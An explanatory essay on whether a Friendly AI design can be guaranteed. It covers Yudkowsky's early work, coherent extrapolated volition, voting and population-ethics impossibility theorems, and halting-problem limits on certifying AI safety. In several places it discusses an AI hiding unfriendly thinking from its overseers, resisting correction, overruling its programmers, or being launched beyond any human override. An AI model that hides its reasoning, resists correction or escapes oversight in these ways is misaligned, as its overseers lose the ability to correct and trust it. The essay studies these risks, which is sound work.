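# Perfectly Friendly AI: whether a design can guarantee friendliness, and what a failure would mean

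## What a perfectly Friendly AI would be

Friendly AI is artificial intelligence whose actions benefit people and do not harm them, however capable it becomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) set out the idea in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length work for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His definition covers any AI that makes real-world plans in pursuit of goals, from one that directs a city's traffic to one however far beyond the human mind. The capital F marks the technical sense, which refers to outward behaviour, so an AI can be Friendly without anything inside it that resembles human friendship.

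A perfectly Friendly AI is an ideal that Yudkowsky asked designers to picture at the start of their work, before they know what is impossible or which compromises they will have to accept. Such an AI always takes the Friendly action, even if a programmer was wrong about what that action was, and it creates no risk.

According to *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of work on AI and human survival, Yudkowsky's writing for the Institute marked a shift towards mathematics and decision theory, the study of how to choose actions by their expected results.

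### Goals, superintelligence, alignment

A goal system is the part of a mind that determines what to aim at and how. Even a thermostat shows goal-directed behaviour, keeping a room near 73 degrees by turning the heating on at 72 and the cooling on at 74. A mind also represents the world as it is and the world as it wants it to be, and chooses actions that it predicts will lead from one to the other. Yudkowsky distinguishes supergoals, which the system values for their own sake, from subgoals, which it values only because it predicts that they lead to a supergoal. An event therefore inherits desirability from what it is predicted to lead to. In his worked example, an action has a net desirability of 14.81, so an event with an 83% chance of leading to that action inherits 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. The event loses this inherited desirability if the prediction turns out to be false.

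Behaviour therefore depends on beliefs as much as on goals. A mind that wants a wet sponge and believes fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire. An AI with a faultless supergoal could still hurt somebody because of one false belief about the world.

A superintelligence is a mind whose abilities far exceed those of humans. It might think as people do but much faster, or it might surpass people as people surpass chimpanzees. Yudkowsky expected AI to reach this level by self-modification, that is, by changing its own program or building its successor. He thought this might take only days or hours, and he considered that both the most likely course and the prudent one for a designer to assume. Self-modification makes Friendliness an unusual engineering problem because the program running a week after launch is no longer the one people inspected beforehand. A safeguard that works only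 while the AI is slow-witted or misinformed also fails once the AI becomes smarter and better informed, so he ruled out such safeguards from the beginning.

Most researchers now use the term "alignment" for the problem of making an AI pursue what people intend or value. Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalls that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, suggested the word in 2014. Drafts of MIRI's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October that year but used "aligned AI" by 20 November. According to the discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined*, MIRI preferred "alignment" to "value alignment" because it did not want people to think that teaching a machine values was the whole problem. The forum post *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* dates the term's wide adoption to 2018, when a research newsletter started using it in April and the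 Alignment Forum, a site for technical posts, took its name from it in July.

"Friendly AI" and the newer term "AI alignment" overlap but don't mean the same thing. One definition of alignment, in *Don't call it AI alignment*, requires systems to "produce all and only the outcomes their creators want". Friendliness concerns people at large, so a system could meet this definition and still be unfriendly if its creators want the wrong thing.

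### Picturing perfection

Yudkowsky begins with an ideal of perfect software. It takes twenty lines of code, runs on an unreliable old computer in 4 kilobytes of memory and never fails. The ideal also requires that the designers know the software never fails and can easily explain why to people who do not program.

It is harder to say what a perfectly Friendly AI would do. He remarks that twenty futurists would give twenty answers. People generally agree on a few cases, such as that the murderous machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator 2* are not Friendly. But even a flat ban on killing, like the one in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, is open to dispute, because it would forbid a doctor to give a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who has asked for it with informed consent. He thinks some of the remaining disagreement comes from different pictures of the AI's job and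 different beliefs about the facts.

Which acts are Friendly depends on the AI's job. One futurist imagines an AI of human ability directing traffic, while another imagines a superintelligence managing all the matter in a solar system, so they describe different Friendly acts. A perfect AI would do whatever is perfectly Friendly in the job people ask it to do, whether that is controlling traffic or managing a solar system.

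To illustrate a disagreement about facts, Yudkowsky invents a planet where the side of the road to drive on is a violent political question. Dexters want the right, Sinisters want the left, and they fight over it in the legislature. Both parties want fewer accidents because both value human life. They disagree about which side produces fewer crashes, which can be tested. A perfectly Friendly traffic controller sends cars to whichever side minimises accidents and doesn't need an opinion on the feud.

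He designed the example to work, and he admits that he cannot think of any interesting real issue that people have argued entirely in such terms. He also admits that the planet's inhabitants would call the matter a moral one. Where two sides want fundamentally different things, accident statistics will not settle what the Friendly act is.

Listing all these conditions, such as one act for a given role and another if certain facts hold, would take far more than twenty lines. A perfectly Friendly AI must therefore also not need explicit instructions for every possible situation. Yudkowsky asks the same of any real Friendly AI, because handling cases that nobody listed is close to what intelligence means.

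A perfect Friendly AI would take the Friendly action even if one of its programmers had got it wrong, and a truly perfect one would do so even if all of them had. If a later researcher wrote *Creating Friendlier AI*, describing a superior design with a completely different philosophy that everybody should have followed from the start, a truly perfect AI would be smart enough to redesign itself along those lines. People would be more inclined to trust the AI's philosophy than that of its original programmers.

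A perfectly Friendly AI would need a standard by which it could be right even when everyone who built it was wrong. Yudkowsky bases this standard on how people choose between moralities as they grow up. They come to prefer views that are consistent and factually accurate, treat different observers alike and don't rely on circular arguments. An AI could apply these tests further than its makers did, though the result must still fit plain intuitions, such as not killing off humanity. His later proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would extrapolate everyone's preferences and combine them fairly, aims for the same standard. However, an AI that overrules all its programmers because they are wrong would look to them much like an AI that has gone wrong itself, so they could switch off a perfect AI because they think it is defective.

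Finally, a perfect Friendly AI creates zero risk and causes its programmers no anxiety. Yudkowsky clarifies in a footnote that the AI gives no justified cause for anxiety, since a programmer who feels none is far from perfect. A truly perfect Friendly AI also removes the worry that somebody defined Friendliness incorrectly, or that the world needed something other than Friendliness. Yudkowsky regards perfection as purely theoretical for AIs below the human level, though he allows that a superintelligence might be perfect for all practical purposes.

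### Designing for error

Yudkowsky describes a perfectly Friendly AI but does not promise one. He says that he is setting perfection aside, and the rest of the work uses other assumptions. He answers the question of what happens if something goes wrong despite every precaution by saying that "nothing in this world is perfectly safe". His aim is then to minimise risk, and he judged that trying hard to build Friendly AI was safer than any alternative, including waiting.

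He takes programmer error to be nearly certain. In his analogy, the engineer of a toll bridge forecasts revenue from half the expected traffic but calculates the bridge's strength for ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Friendly AI needs the same wide safety margin as the strength calculation. Designers should assume buggy code, hardware corrupted by radiation, thinking so opaque that the AI could probably hide unfriendly thoughts, and programmers who have made fundamental philosophical mistakes. The design must be able to recover from all of these. It must also avoid a catastrophic failure of Friendliness, after which the AI no longer wants to be Friendly or the means of correcting it no longer work.

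Yudkowsky divides the work needed for that kind of recovery into content, acquisition and structure. Content is the ability to make particular decisions correctly. In the traffic controller, it might be the rule that sends cars to the right. Acquisition is the ability to learn what is Friendly. For the controller, this would mean being able to discover, from accident figures or a programmer's explanation, that the left is safer. Structure is whatever makes the AI want to learn what is Friendly. It would lead the controller to treat the discovery as an improvement and not as an attack on its rule.

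People argue mostly about content, which he thinks is the least difficult part. If the AI can learn, mistakes in content are still risks, but small ones, because the AI can find and fix them. Acquisition is probably harder than structure in absolute terms, but anyone who builds an AI clever enough to need Friendliness must already have solved the general problem of learning. That leaves structure as the problem specific to Friendly AI. He also thinks this problem is bounded. Human genes carry a limited amount of information for wiring up the hippocampus, a brain region that goes on to encode a lifetime of memories. A design of limited size might similarly allow unlimited moral learning.

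In Yudkowsky's design, the AI has a reason to seek correction because it is uncertain about its supergoals. It holds hypotheses about what Friendliness is and treats a programmer's statements as evidence. If its supergoals were correct by definition, any change would work against them, and an AI that noticed this would have a reason to resist its programmers. Yudkowsky gives the example of a programmer who types "You have been Fierndly", then a correction, then an explanation that the first version was a typing error. To make sense of these messages, the AI has to model the programmer's intention separately from what she typed. Later it encounters errors of thought, where a programmer bases a decision on a false belief, evidence refutes the belief, and she issues a correction. The AI gradually learns to follow what its programmers meant, even where they expressed it badly.

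He does not think this is enough. If the fault lies in the structure, an AI that cannot represent structural faults cannot repair it. So he adds a layer in which the AI regards itself as the product of a chain of causes, some valid and some, like the typing error, extraneous. The AI then works out what the chain would have produced without the extraneous causes. Fallible people write this layer too, which raises the worry of a regress. Such layers reduce how much has to be right the first time, but some part still does. In 2001 this was only a design, and the Institute had not begun coding its own AI.

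The design also leaves a self-modifying AI able to change its own goals, and Yudkowsky argues against trying to prevent this. He gives the example of Gandhi, who could have become evil but did not want to because it would have hurt people. A Friendly AI would have full access to its goals and would reject harmful changes for the same reason. He adds that whether its evolving philosophy would be *knowably* Friendly is a different question.

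### Friendly, knowably Friendly, guaranteed

Whether an AI is Friendly and whether its design guarantees Friendliness are different questions, which discussions of safe AI often blur. Calling an AI Friendly is a claim about what it does, and that claim could be true by luck. Yudkowsky would accept an AI that always chose the first option in alphabetical order, if that produced Friendly behaviour and continued to do so through self-modification. He also discusses Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat whose rules of thumb could rewrite one another. If it had become superintelligent when Lenat switched it on, nothing in its design would have steered it towards Friendliness, though it might conceivably have turned out Friendly by accident.

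Whether people know that an AI is Friendly depends on their evidence. Yudkowsky proposed gathering some of it through "wisdom tournaments", in which a simulated version of the AI faces moral tests with half its brain shut down, false information, deliberate bugs in its code, and its safeguards turned off. Passing every test under those conditions would be strong evidence, but it would not be conclusive if, as he cautiously assumed, an opaque AI could hide its unfriendly thinking.

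The claim that a design guarantees Friendliness is stronger still. It means that any AI engineers build to that design will be Friendly, so nobody has to find out afterwards whether it is. People who can check the reasoning behind the guarantee know that the AI is Friendly, which implies that it is. The reverse does not hold, because a spotless record does not guarantee Friendliness, and an AI may be Friendly even if nobody can prove it.

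### What a guarantee could mean

"Guarantee" can mean a universal check, a design proof or a risk bound, and an argument that rules out one may not rule out the others.

A universal check would be a procedure that correctly judges whether any given AI program is Friendly. A simpler example is a checker that reads any program, together with its input, and reports whether the program will ever stop running. Some cases are easy, such as a program that prints one word and stops, or one whose only instruction is to repeat itself. But the checker has to be right about every program, including those written to defeat it. This task is called the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved that no computer program can solve it. Yudkowsky explains the result in his glossary but does not apply it there to Friendliness, and showing what it implies for an AI takes a separate argument.

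A design proof requires much less. It shows that one particular design, which engineers have kept orderly enough to reason about, meets a specification (an exact statement of what the system must and must not do) under stated assumptions. For example, the controller for the traffic lights at a crossroads might repeat four states in a fixed order: green for north–south, red all round, green for east–west, red all round. The specification is that the lights never show green both ways. None of the four states does, and the program cannot reach any other state, which completes the proof. The proof assumes that the lamps respond correctly to the controller and that nothing corrupts the controller's memory. It also covers only what the specification mentions, so a controller that always showed red in every direction would pass, even though no traffic could move.

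In 2001 Yudkowsky doubted that minds could be proven correct. His "Law of Pragmatism" holds that any form of thinking with a provably correct implementation is too simple to contribute much to intelligence. He allowed very few exceptions, including Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Even if the law is right, it doesn't rule out proofs about simpler parts of an intelligent system, such as a mechanism that limits what the system can access.

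A risk bound is a justified upper limit, above zero, on the probability of harm. Suppose a traffic AI completes 3,000 independent trial days without causing a crash. If it caused crashes on at least one day in a thousand on average, the chance of this result would be less than 5% (0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.0497). Engineers can then say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one day in a thousand. They are assuming that later days will resemble the trial days, which is false if the AI rewrites itself or behaves differently under test.

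Theory can also put a bound on a risk. Yudkowsky cites the Manhattan Project physicists, who allegedly estimated a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Later calculations ruled this out. The early estimate was only as reliable as the physics behind it. Yudkowsky found it disturbing that, as far as he knew, nobody had made even a rough estimate of this kind for Eurisko.

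A risk bound openly allows some risk, whereas the 2001 ideal allowed none. Yudkowsky's test for when to launch also allows some, since it weighs the AI's risk against the dangers of delay. A design proof can reduce the risk to zero, but only for the failures that its specification excludes and only while its assumptions hold. The specification for the crossroads fits in one sentence. One of Yudkowsky's short summaries of Friendliness included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but he wrote it for human readers, who could fill in the rest, and not for a machine.

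## Whether there is one standard of Friendliness to meet

A proof that a design is Friendly needs a specification of Friendliness, and people disagree about what it should contain. A sceptic could argue from this that perfect Friendliness is undefined. On this argument, some people would disagree about what is best even if they all knew the same facts, so no single course of action would be perfectly Friendly and an AI's makers would have no defined standard to guarantee.

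The last step is the weak one. People who disagree about some futures may agree about others, so a standard could exist but be incomplete. How much the disagreement matters depends on how much of it would remain if people were better informed, and on whether an AI has to rank every possible future or only avoid the bad ones.

### Respecting each person's will

In 2001 Yudkowsky adopted "volition-based Friendliness" as his working model. The AI avoids causing pain, death or alteration against anyone's will, tries to do something about them when it sees them happening, and otherwise tries to fulfil people's requests. It therefore doesn't need a view on many moral disputes. For example, it doesn't have to decide whether life is better than death, because nobody may interfere with a person who chooses life, and probably not with one who chooses death either.

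The model works best when a choice affects only the person who makes it and that person is able to choose. Yudkowsky discusses a hard case from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which people live as software under an unbreakable rule against intervention without consent. A citizen who goes mad can suffer for tens of thousands of years with a mind too damaged to authorise help. Yudkowsky asks how the rule defines consent and why the citizen did not authorise help in advance. Respect for volition does not answer these questions, so somebody has to answer them before applying it.

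Dividing shared resources raises a similar problem. Yudkowsky suggests giving each of the six billion people then alive an equal share of the solar system. Redividing it every time someone made a copy of themselves could soon leave everyone poor, so he adds that each new person must receive a minimum amount of living space from somebody's existing share. He also expects that a Friendly AI would stop people from creating minds to torture, even on their own computers. These rules are plausible, but they don't follow from individual volition alone, since the volition of a person who rejects equal shares counts too.

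### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) replaced this with a proposal that the AI predict what all of humanity would want if people were better informed and wiser, and act where those wishes agree.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is A but his volition is B, because he would have asked for B had he known where the diamond was. Extrapolating Fred's volition means predicting what he would want if he knew more, thought faster, were more the person he wishes he were, and had grown up further with other people.

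Fred's wish to be a better person matters when he decides to kill Steve. He says that Steve hurts others, but he invented that reason, and his real motive is hatred. He believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI leaves the murder out of his volition.

Yudkowsky describes three quantities that affect how far the AI should rely on such a prediction, though he calls them ad hoc:

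- Spread is unpredictability. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition about bananas is spread out.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. You would not want the banana if you got it, but you would complain if you didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you now. At short distance you would readily agree. At medium distance you would need long education and argument, and at long distance you would find the wish incomprehensible.

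The AI then looks for coherence, which is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes with no strong opposition. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might override a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if there is an 80% probability that our distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow, the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

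He no longer wanted to start from each individual's volition, which the 2001 model had suggested. If the AI begins by giving every person a separate domain, nobody can later redesign the rules that separate the domains, and any mistake in those rules is permanent. A collective procedure can still lead to an individual one. Infants are also a problem for a purely individual procedure, because a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, and extrapolating the infant's mind alone might produce a very powerful infant.

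Yudkowsky expected much disagreement to disappear under extrapolation, because some of it comes from factual mistakes, poor reasoning, or impulses that people would rather not have. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out, because each side hates the other, while goodwill towards everybody adds up. He had no evidence that this would be enough. He thought it unlikely that most people lack any wish to be better, but he called his own reasoning for this worthless.

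Where people do not converge, the AI should leave their options open and wait for them to decide. If the extrapolation is too chaotic, a young AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely rather than guess. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent. The designers could then try a few other reasonable definitions of "want", but they must not force an agreement that isn't there.

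Yudkowsky's answer to the sceptic is therefore that there is a common standard to the extent that people's extrapolated wishes agree. That standard might not be unique, because programmers have to write the first definition of volition, and he allows that different reasonable definitions could lead to different stable results. He does not mind this as long as people end up somewhere good to live. The procedure is only a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace.

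### A vote that goes in circles

Combining people's wishes can still be difficult when everyone is better informed. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have learned all the relevant facts, thought for as long as they like, and still rank three futures differently. In the first, humanity expands to other stars; in the second, people stay on Earth in biological bodies; and in the third, people upload themselves and live as software.

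| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Expand | Stay | Upload |
| Ben | Stay | Upload | Expand |
| Chloe | Upload | Expand | Stay |

Ana and Chloe prefer expanding to staying, Ana and Ben prefer staying to uploading, and Ben and Chloe prefer uploading to expanding. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a circle, so every future loses to another by two votes to one. If the three hold a knockout vote, the winner depends on which pair they vote on first. If they start with expanding and staying, expanding wins and then loses to uploading. If they start with staying and uploading, staying wins and then loses to expanding.

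The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that using another voting rule does not avoid this kind of problem. His theorem concerns any rule that combines a finite group's members' rankings of three or more options, whatever those rankings are, into one complete ranking without circles. The rule must place one option above another whenever everybody does, and how it ranks any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that only dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meet all these conditions.

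In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that Arrow's premises may not apply to AI. Voters' rankings alone don't show whose preference is stronger, but an AI might be able to compare strengths. He also mentions the need to discourage tactical voting, though strictly that is the subject of a related theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite.

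Counting how strongly people hold their preferences can break the circle. Suppose Ana gives expanding 10 points, staying 9 and uploading 0. Ben gives staying 10, uploading 3 and expanding 0. Chloe gives uploading 10, expanding 2 and staying 0. Staying now wins with 19 points, against 13 for uploading and 12 for expanding. But if Chloe feels everything twice as strongly as the others and her points should count double, uploading beats staying by 23 points to 19. Coherent extrapolated volition also weighs strength, so Arrow's theorem does not rule it out. Its designers would, however, have to justify a common scale for measuring different people's preferences.

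### When a common scale is not enough

Eckersley is more worried about conflicts that would remain even with such a scale. He takes his main examples from population ethics, which compares futures with different numbers of people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several impossibility theorems in this field, and the simplest can be worked through with invented numbers for how well people's lives go.

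Population A has a million people, each with an excellent life worth 100. A life worth 3 or less is barely worth living.

- Population B raises those million people to 101 and adds 999 million people at 1. The original people are better off and the newcomers have lives worth living, so B is no worse than A.
- Population C has a billion people, all at 2. It has no inequality, and its total is 2 billion against 1.1 billion for B. Someone who dislikes inequality should therefore think C at least as good as B, at least if the added crowd is large enough.
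- Population D has a billion people, all at 3. Everyone is better off than in C, so D is better than C.

These steps imply that D is better than A. But many people think that some population with excellent lives, such as A, is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living, however large. That would make A at least as good as D, which contradicts the first conclusion.

The theorem shows that no complete and consistent ranking of populations can satisfy all four intuitions. A ranking could still be correct if one of the intuitions is mistaken. The philosopher Michael Huemer, for example, argues that an enormous population with lives barely worth living can be better than a small, very happy one. Eckersley replies that building any such view into an AI would be irresponsible while people are so uncertain and divided about it.

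He also argues that learning values from people does not avoid the problem. If human supervisors compare the populations two at a time, their answers may contain the contradiction, and a system that turns those answers into one complete ranking would then have to overrule some of them. The same theorems apply to measures already in use, such as the quality-adjusted life year, which Britain's National Health Service uses to value treatments.

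The sceptic is therefore right that no AI, however intelligent, can be perfect if perfection requires a complete ranking of futures that respects all of these intuitions. But that is a very demanding standard, and an AI may be able to act well without such a ranking.

### Acting under moral uncertainty

One of Eckersley's replies is to give the AI a partial ordering, which lets it judge that one future is better than another, that they are equally good, or that it cannot compare them. He proves that the AI must leave at least two comparisons in such a circle undecided. If it leaves only the comparison between A and D undecided, the other three still settle it by implying that D is better than A. So the AI must also leave another comparison undecided, such as whether B is no worse than A.

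His other reply is to give the AI probabilities over complete rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the intuitions in the circle, so in a circle of *n* steps the AI must assign at least one intuition a probability of 1/*n* or more of being broken. For the four steps from A to D and back, that is at least 25%.

The vote between Ana, Ben and Chloe illustrates the bound. Suppose an AI thinks each person's ranking has a one-in-three chance of being the right one. It then believes with probability two-thirds that expanding is better than staying, that staying is better than uploading, and that uploading is better than expanding. Each of these majority verdicts has a one-in-three chance of being wrong, and no other set of probabilities would make all three chances lower than one in three.

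The AI still has to do something. It could search for a clearly better option, ask a person, choose at random or do nothing, but Eckersley says that none of these is ideal. He suggests one rule in which the AI takes the action most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise asks for supervision. Yudkowsky's young AI would also call a programmer instead of guessing. But a patient may die while a hospital's system waits for advice, and the human adviser may be no better able to decide.

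Assigning probabilities to moral rankings gives an AI a defensible way to act, but it can't make the AI perfect. If one ranking is correct, an AI that acts on a two-thirds probability will sometimes choose wrongly, whereas the ideal AI described in 2001 always takes the Friendly action. If no ranking is correct, some choices have no Friendly answer.

Eckersley thinks uncertainty might also make powerful AIs less dangerous. He conjectures that an AI completely certain of an open-ended goal will nearly always try to disempower others, and that an AI uncertain about its goal will do so only when those others threaten a wide range of goals. He offers no proof of either.

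### Who chooses the standard

Even if a fair standard exists, the people who control AI may not choose it. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, made this objection in 2003, and Yudkowsky (2003) answered it point by point in a mailing list post, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. Hibbard expected corporations and governments to own the most powerful AIs. Corporations would give them the goal of profit, and governments the goal of political and military power. The Institute's guidelines used words such as "good" and "mistaken" without defining them strictly, so these owners could interpret them to suit themselves. Hibbard concluded that only a public movement, backed by a regulator that monitored AI projects, could make them protect everyone's interests.

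Yudkowsky replied that there was nothing to fight over. He argued that anyone who knows how to give an AI a chosen set of values also knows how to give it values that represent the whole species. Without that knowledge, a person who tries to install a selfish goal will fail to control the AI and may destroy the world, themselves included. He found it hard to believe that someone who had mastered the problem would use that knowledge for something "so small and mean".

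Much of his reply depends on that belief, which is a guess about character. Someone who knew how to install fair values could use that knowledge equally well for an unfair purpose. He also assumes an AI that improves itself very quickly. Yudkowsky conceded that he might regard AIs that have large social effects but lack this ability as a matter of ordinary politics, which is how Hibbard regarded all of them.

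Hibbard's remedy, regulation, also has a weakness, because a regulator has to recognise a safe design. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that nobody could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI if followed and that would also let a court verify that it had been followed. Even if he was right, regulation could still stop some owners from installing plainly selfish goals. Apart from a separate dispute over training an AI's goals, the two men disagreed mainly about who could be trusted to choose the standard, and Hibbard did not show that no fair standard exists.

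### Whether people would like the result

In 2020, Robert James Boyles and Jeremiah Joven Joaquin raised the bleaker objection that Friendly AIs would not be that friendly. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal allows for such an outcome. He imagines that 80% of people remain selfish even after extrapolation. They might vote to let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them, since the rule would not harm the voters. He called such a result a real possibility.

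He nevertheless refused to prevent it by writing a bill of rights into the AI, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He suggested that the AI might need a Last Judge, a person who looks at the predicted outcome before launch and can only approve it or stop it. The judge could err in either direction. Yudkowsky points out that even most Americans who opposed slavery in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, so a judge horrified by a predicted future might be looking at either a moral disaster or moral progress.

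The objection shows that an AI can be "Friendly" in one sense and not in another. It may do what people would want after a great deal of moral growth and still seem hostile to the people alive when it starts. They would have to trust the extrapolation, and they could check only the parts they understood. The objection doesn't establish that every Friendly AI would turn out badly.

### Whether a kind master is still a master

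The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people would lose their freedom even if Friendly AI succeeded, because a benevolent superintelligence would still be their master. His argument relies on the republican idea of freedom in political philosophy, which holds that a slave whose owner never interferes is still unfree because the owner could interfere at any time.

In 2001 Yudkowsky answered a related worry by distinguishing absolute physical power from absolute social power. An AI could have the power to rearrange every atom in the solar system and still not behave like a dictator. He thought that humans abuse power because they evolved to do so, and that an AI need not share the tendency. This answers the fear of abuse but not Sparrow's complaint, which is about the power itself.

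The 2004 proposal does more to limit the AI's role. Yudkowsky hoped the AI would set a few background rules that people could understand, and that people would decide matters by direct vote once they were wise enough. The AI would replace itself or shut down if extrapolated humanity did not want such an AI. But the AI's own extrapolation would determine when any of this happened. Yudkowsky also expected the programmers to set the AI irrevocably in motion at some point, after which nobody could overrule it.

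Sparrow's objection succeeds against an AI of that kind. It has less force against an AI that people can stop whenever they like, but such an AI could not be relied on to do the right thing when everyone with access to the switch was wrong, and the 2001 ideal requires that reliability. If people value having no master, perfect Friendliness has conflicting requirements.

### A minimum standard

Nearly everyone rejects the worst outcomes, even if they disagree about the best ones. In 2001 Yudkowsky remarked that if 95% of people agree that an AI wiping out humanity would be bad, programmers have at least one definite target. The 95% figure was only an illustration, but few people would dispute the point. He added that critics rely on this agreement when they warn that an AI might interpret an instruction in some horrible way, because they assume everyone listening will find the result horrible.

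Such a minimum standard also works despite the voting circle. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe add human extinction to their list and all rank it last. Extinction loses three to none against every other future. The vote still has no winner, but an AI can rule out extinction and leave them to debate the rest.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, proposed a modest ethical standard in 2015 in reply to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The designers would name a group of admirable people who are now dead and tell the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The AI could learn about them from their biographies but could not manipulate them into changing their minds. Designers could use this standard without first settling moral philosophy. It would work poorly as a complete account of Friendliness, since the dead had no opinion about many new technologies and some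 of them approved of practices that people now condemn. These problems matter less if the standard is only meant to rule out catastrophe.

Even a minimum standard needs some judgement about risk. Almost any large action might slightly change the chance of extinction, so an AI forbidden to increase it could hardly act at all. An AI told only to reduce that chance might lock everybody up for their own safety. The designers would have to decide how much risk to allow and what else to protect. People may disagree about both, though much less than they would about the best possible future.

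Conceptual argument can establish that a standard of Friendliness exists and rule out some ideals as contradictory, but it cannot establish that engineers will build an AI that meets the standard. Yudkowsky gives the example of designers who train an AI to make people smile, and it then covers the solar system with tiny smiling faces. Everyone, including the designers, would agree that this was a failure, but the AI would not have learned the standard they shared.

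## What computability theory proves about certifying an AI

Suppose designers want to check AIs against an unambiguous rule much simpler than Friendliness, such as never opening a certain vault. Computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can and cannot work out, shows that no procedure can correctly judge every program against even this rule. The result does not rule out a proof about one particular design, so some writers go too far when they conclude that nobody can ever guarantee a Friendly AI.

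### Why no checker can predict every program

Running a program will eventually show that it stops, if it does, but no amount of waiting can prove that it never will, because a program still running after a million steps might stop at the next one. A checker that always answers would have to do something other than wait, such as analyse the code.

Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. The modern version of the proof starts by supposing that a checker called Halts can do this. A program is text, so it can also serve as an input.

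Suppose a second program, Contrary, takes the text of any program and uses Halts to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text. Contrary goes into an endless loop if Halts reports that the program would stop, and stops if Halts reports that the program would run forever.

The final step is to run Contrary on its own text. If Halts reports that Contrary will stop, Contrary loops forever. If Halts reports that Contrary will run forever, Contrary stops. Halts is wrong either way. The argument doesn't depend on how Halts works or who wrote it, so no checker can always be right, even one written by a superintelligence.

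### From stopping to doing harm

The same result applies to harm. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives a short version of the argument, which he credits to Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues. For any machine and any input, one can write a program that simulates the machine on that input, without letting the simulation affect the outside world, and then opens the vault if the simulation stops.

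This program opens the vault if and only if the machine stops, so it is safe if the machine never stops and unsafe if it does. A universal check for safety would therefore solve the halting problem, because anyone could write this program for a given machine and use the check to find out whether the machine stops. No program can solve the halting problem, so no program can be a universal check for safety.

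Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. A program could, for example, try 4, 6, 8 and so on, and open the vault if it finds an even number that is not such a sum. This program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but they have not proved the conjecture.

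Pérez-Acle ran this program for up to a million steps, which covered every even number up to 2,000,004, and it never broke the rule. He also ran a similar program based on the false claim that every square is below one million, and that one broke the rule at step 1,001. Testing catches a violation that comes early enough, but it cannot show whether one would occur after the test ends.

The Goldbach program is only a few lines long and anyone can read it, but certifying it as safe would require proving Goldbach's conjecture. A mathematician could still find a proof. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to judge.

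Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that for almost any property of a program's behaviour, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, and that some programs have and others lack.

The proof uses the same trick. If a program that runs forever and does nothing visible lacks the property, we can pick another program, Q, that has it. We can then build a program that silently simulates a given machine and behaves like Q if the simulation stops. This new program has the property exactly when the machine stops, so a check for the property would solve the halting problem. If the do-nothing program has the property, the same argument works with a Q that lacks it.

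Yudkowsky defined Friendliness by outward behaviour, which is the kind of property Rice's theorem covers. The theorem applies to any definition of Friendliness that some programs meet and others don't.

A checker can, however, decide some properties of a program's text, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. For example, it can easily count a program's states, and it can confirm that a program contains no instruction for opening the vault. A program without that instruction will never open the vault, so this check never passes a dangerous program. But it rejects some harmless ones, including the Goldbach program if the conjecture is true.

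### The conclusion drawn about AI

The claim that Friendly AI is unprovable goes back at least to a 2006 blog post by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues published a formal version, *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. They used the halting problem and Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide, for every AI, whether it would harm people or whether anyone could contain it.

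*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey that a peer-reviewed journal later accepted, includes this work in a catalogue of theorems about what AI cannot do, sorted by the kind of obstacle involved. It classes Arrow's theorem about voting and the impossibility results in population ethics as trade-offs, in which nobody can have every desirable feature, and the results based on Turing and Rice as limits on deduction. Brcic and Yampolskiy considered the limits on deduction the most damaging for AI safety. They concluded that "proofs of 100% guarantees of safety cannot ever be obtained", but thought that probabilistic guarantees were still possible.

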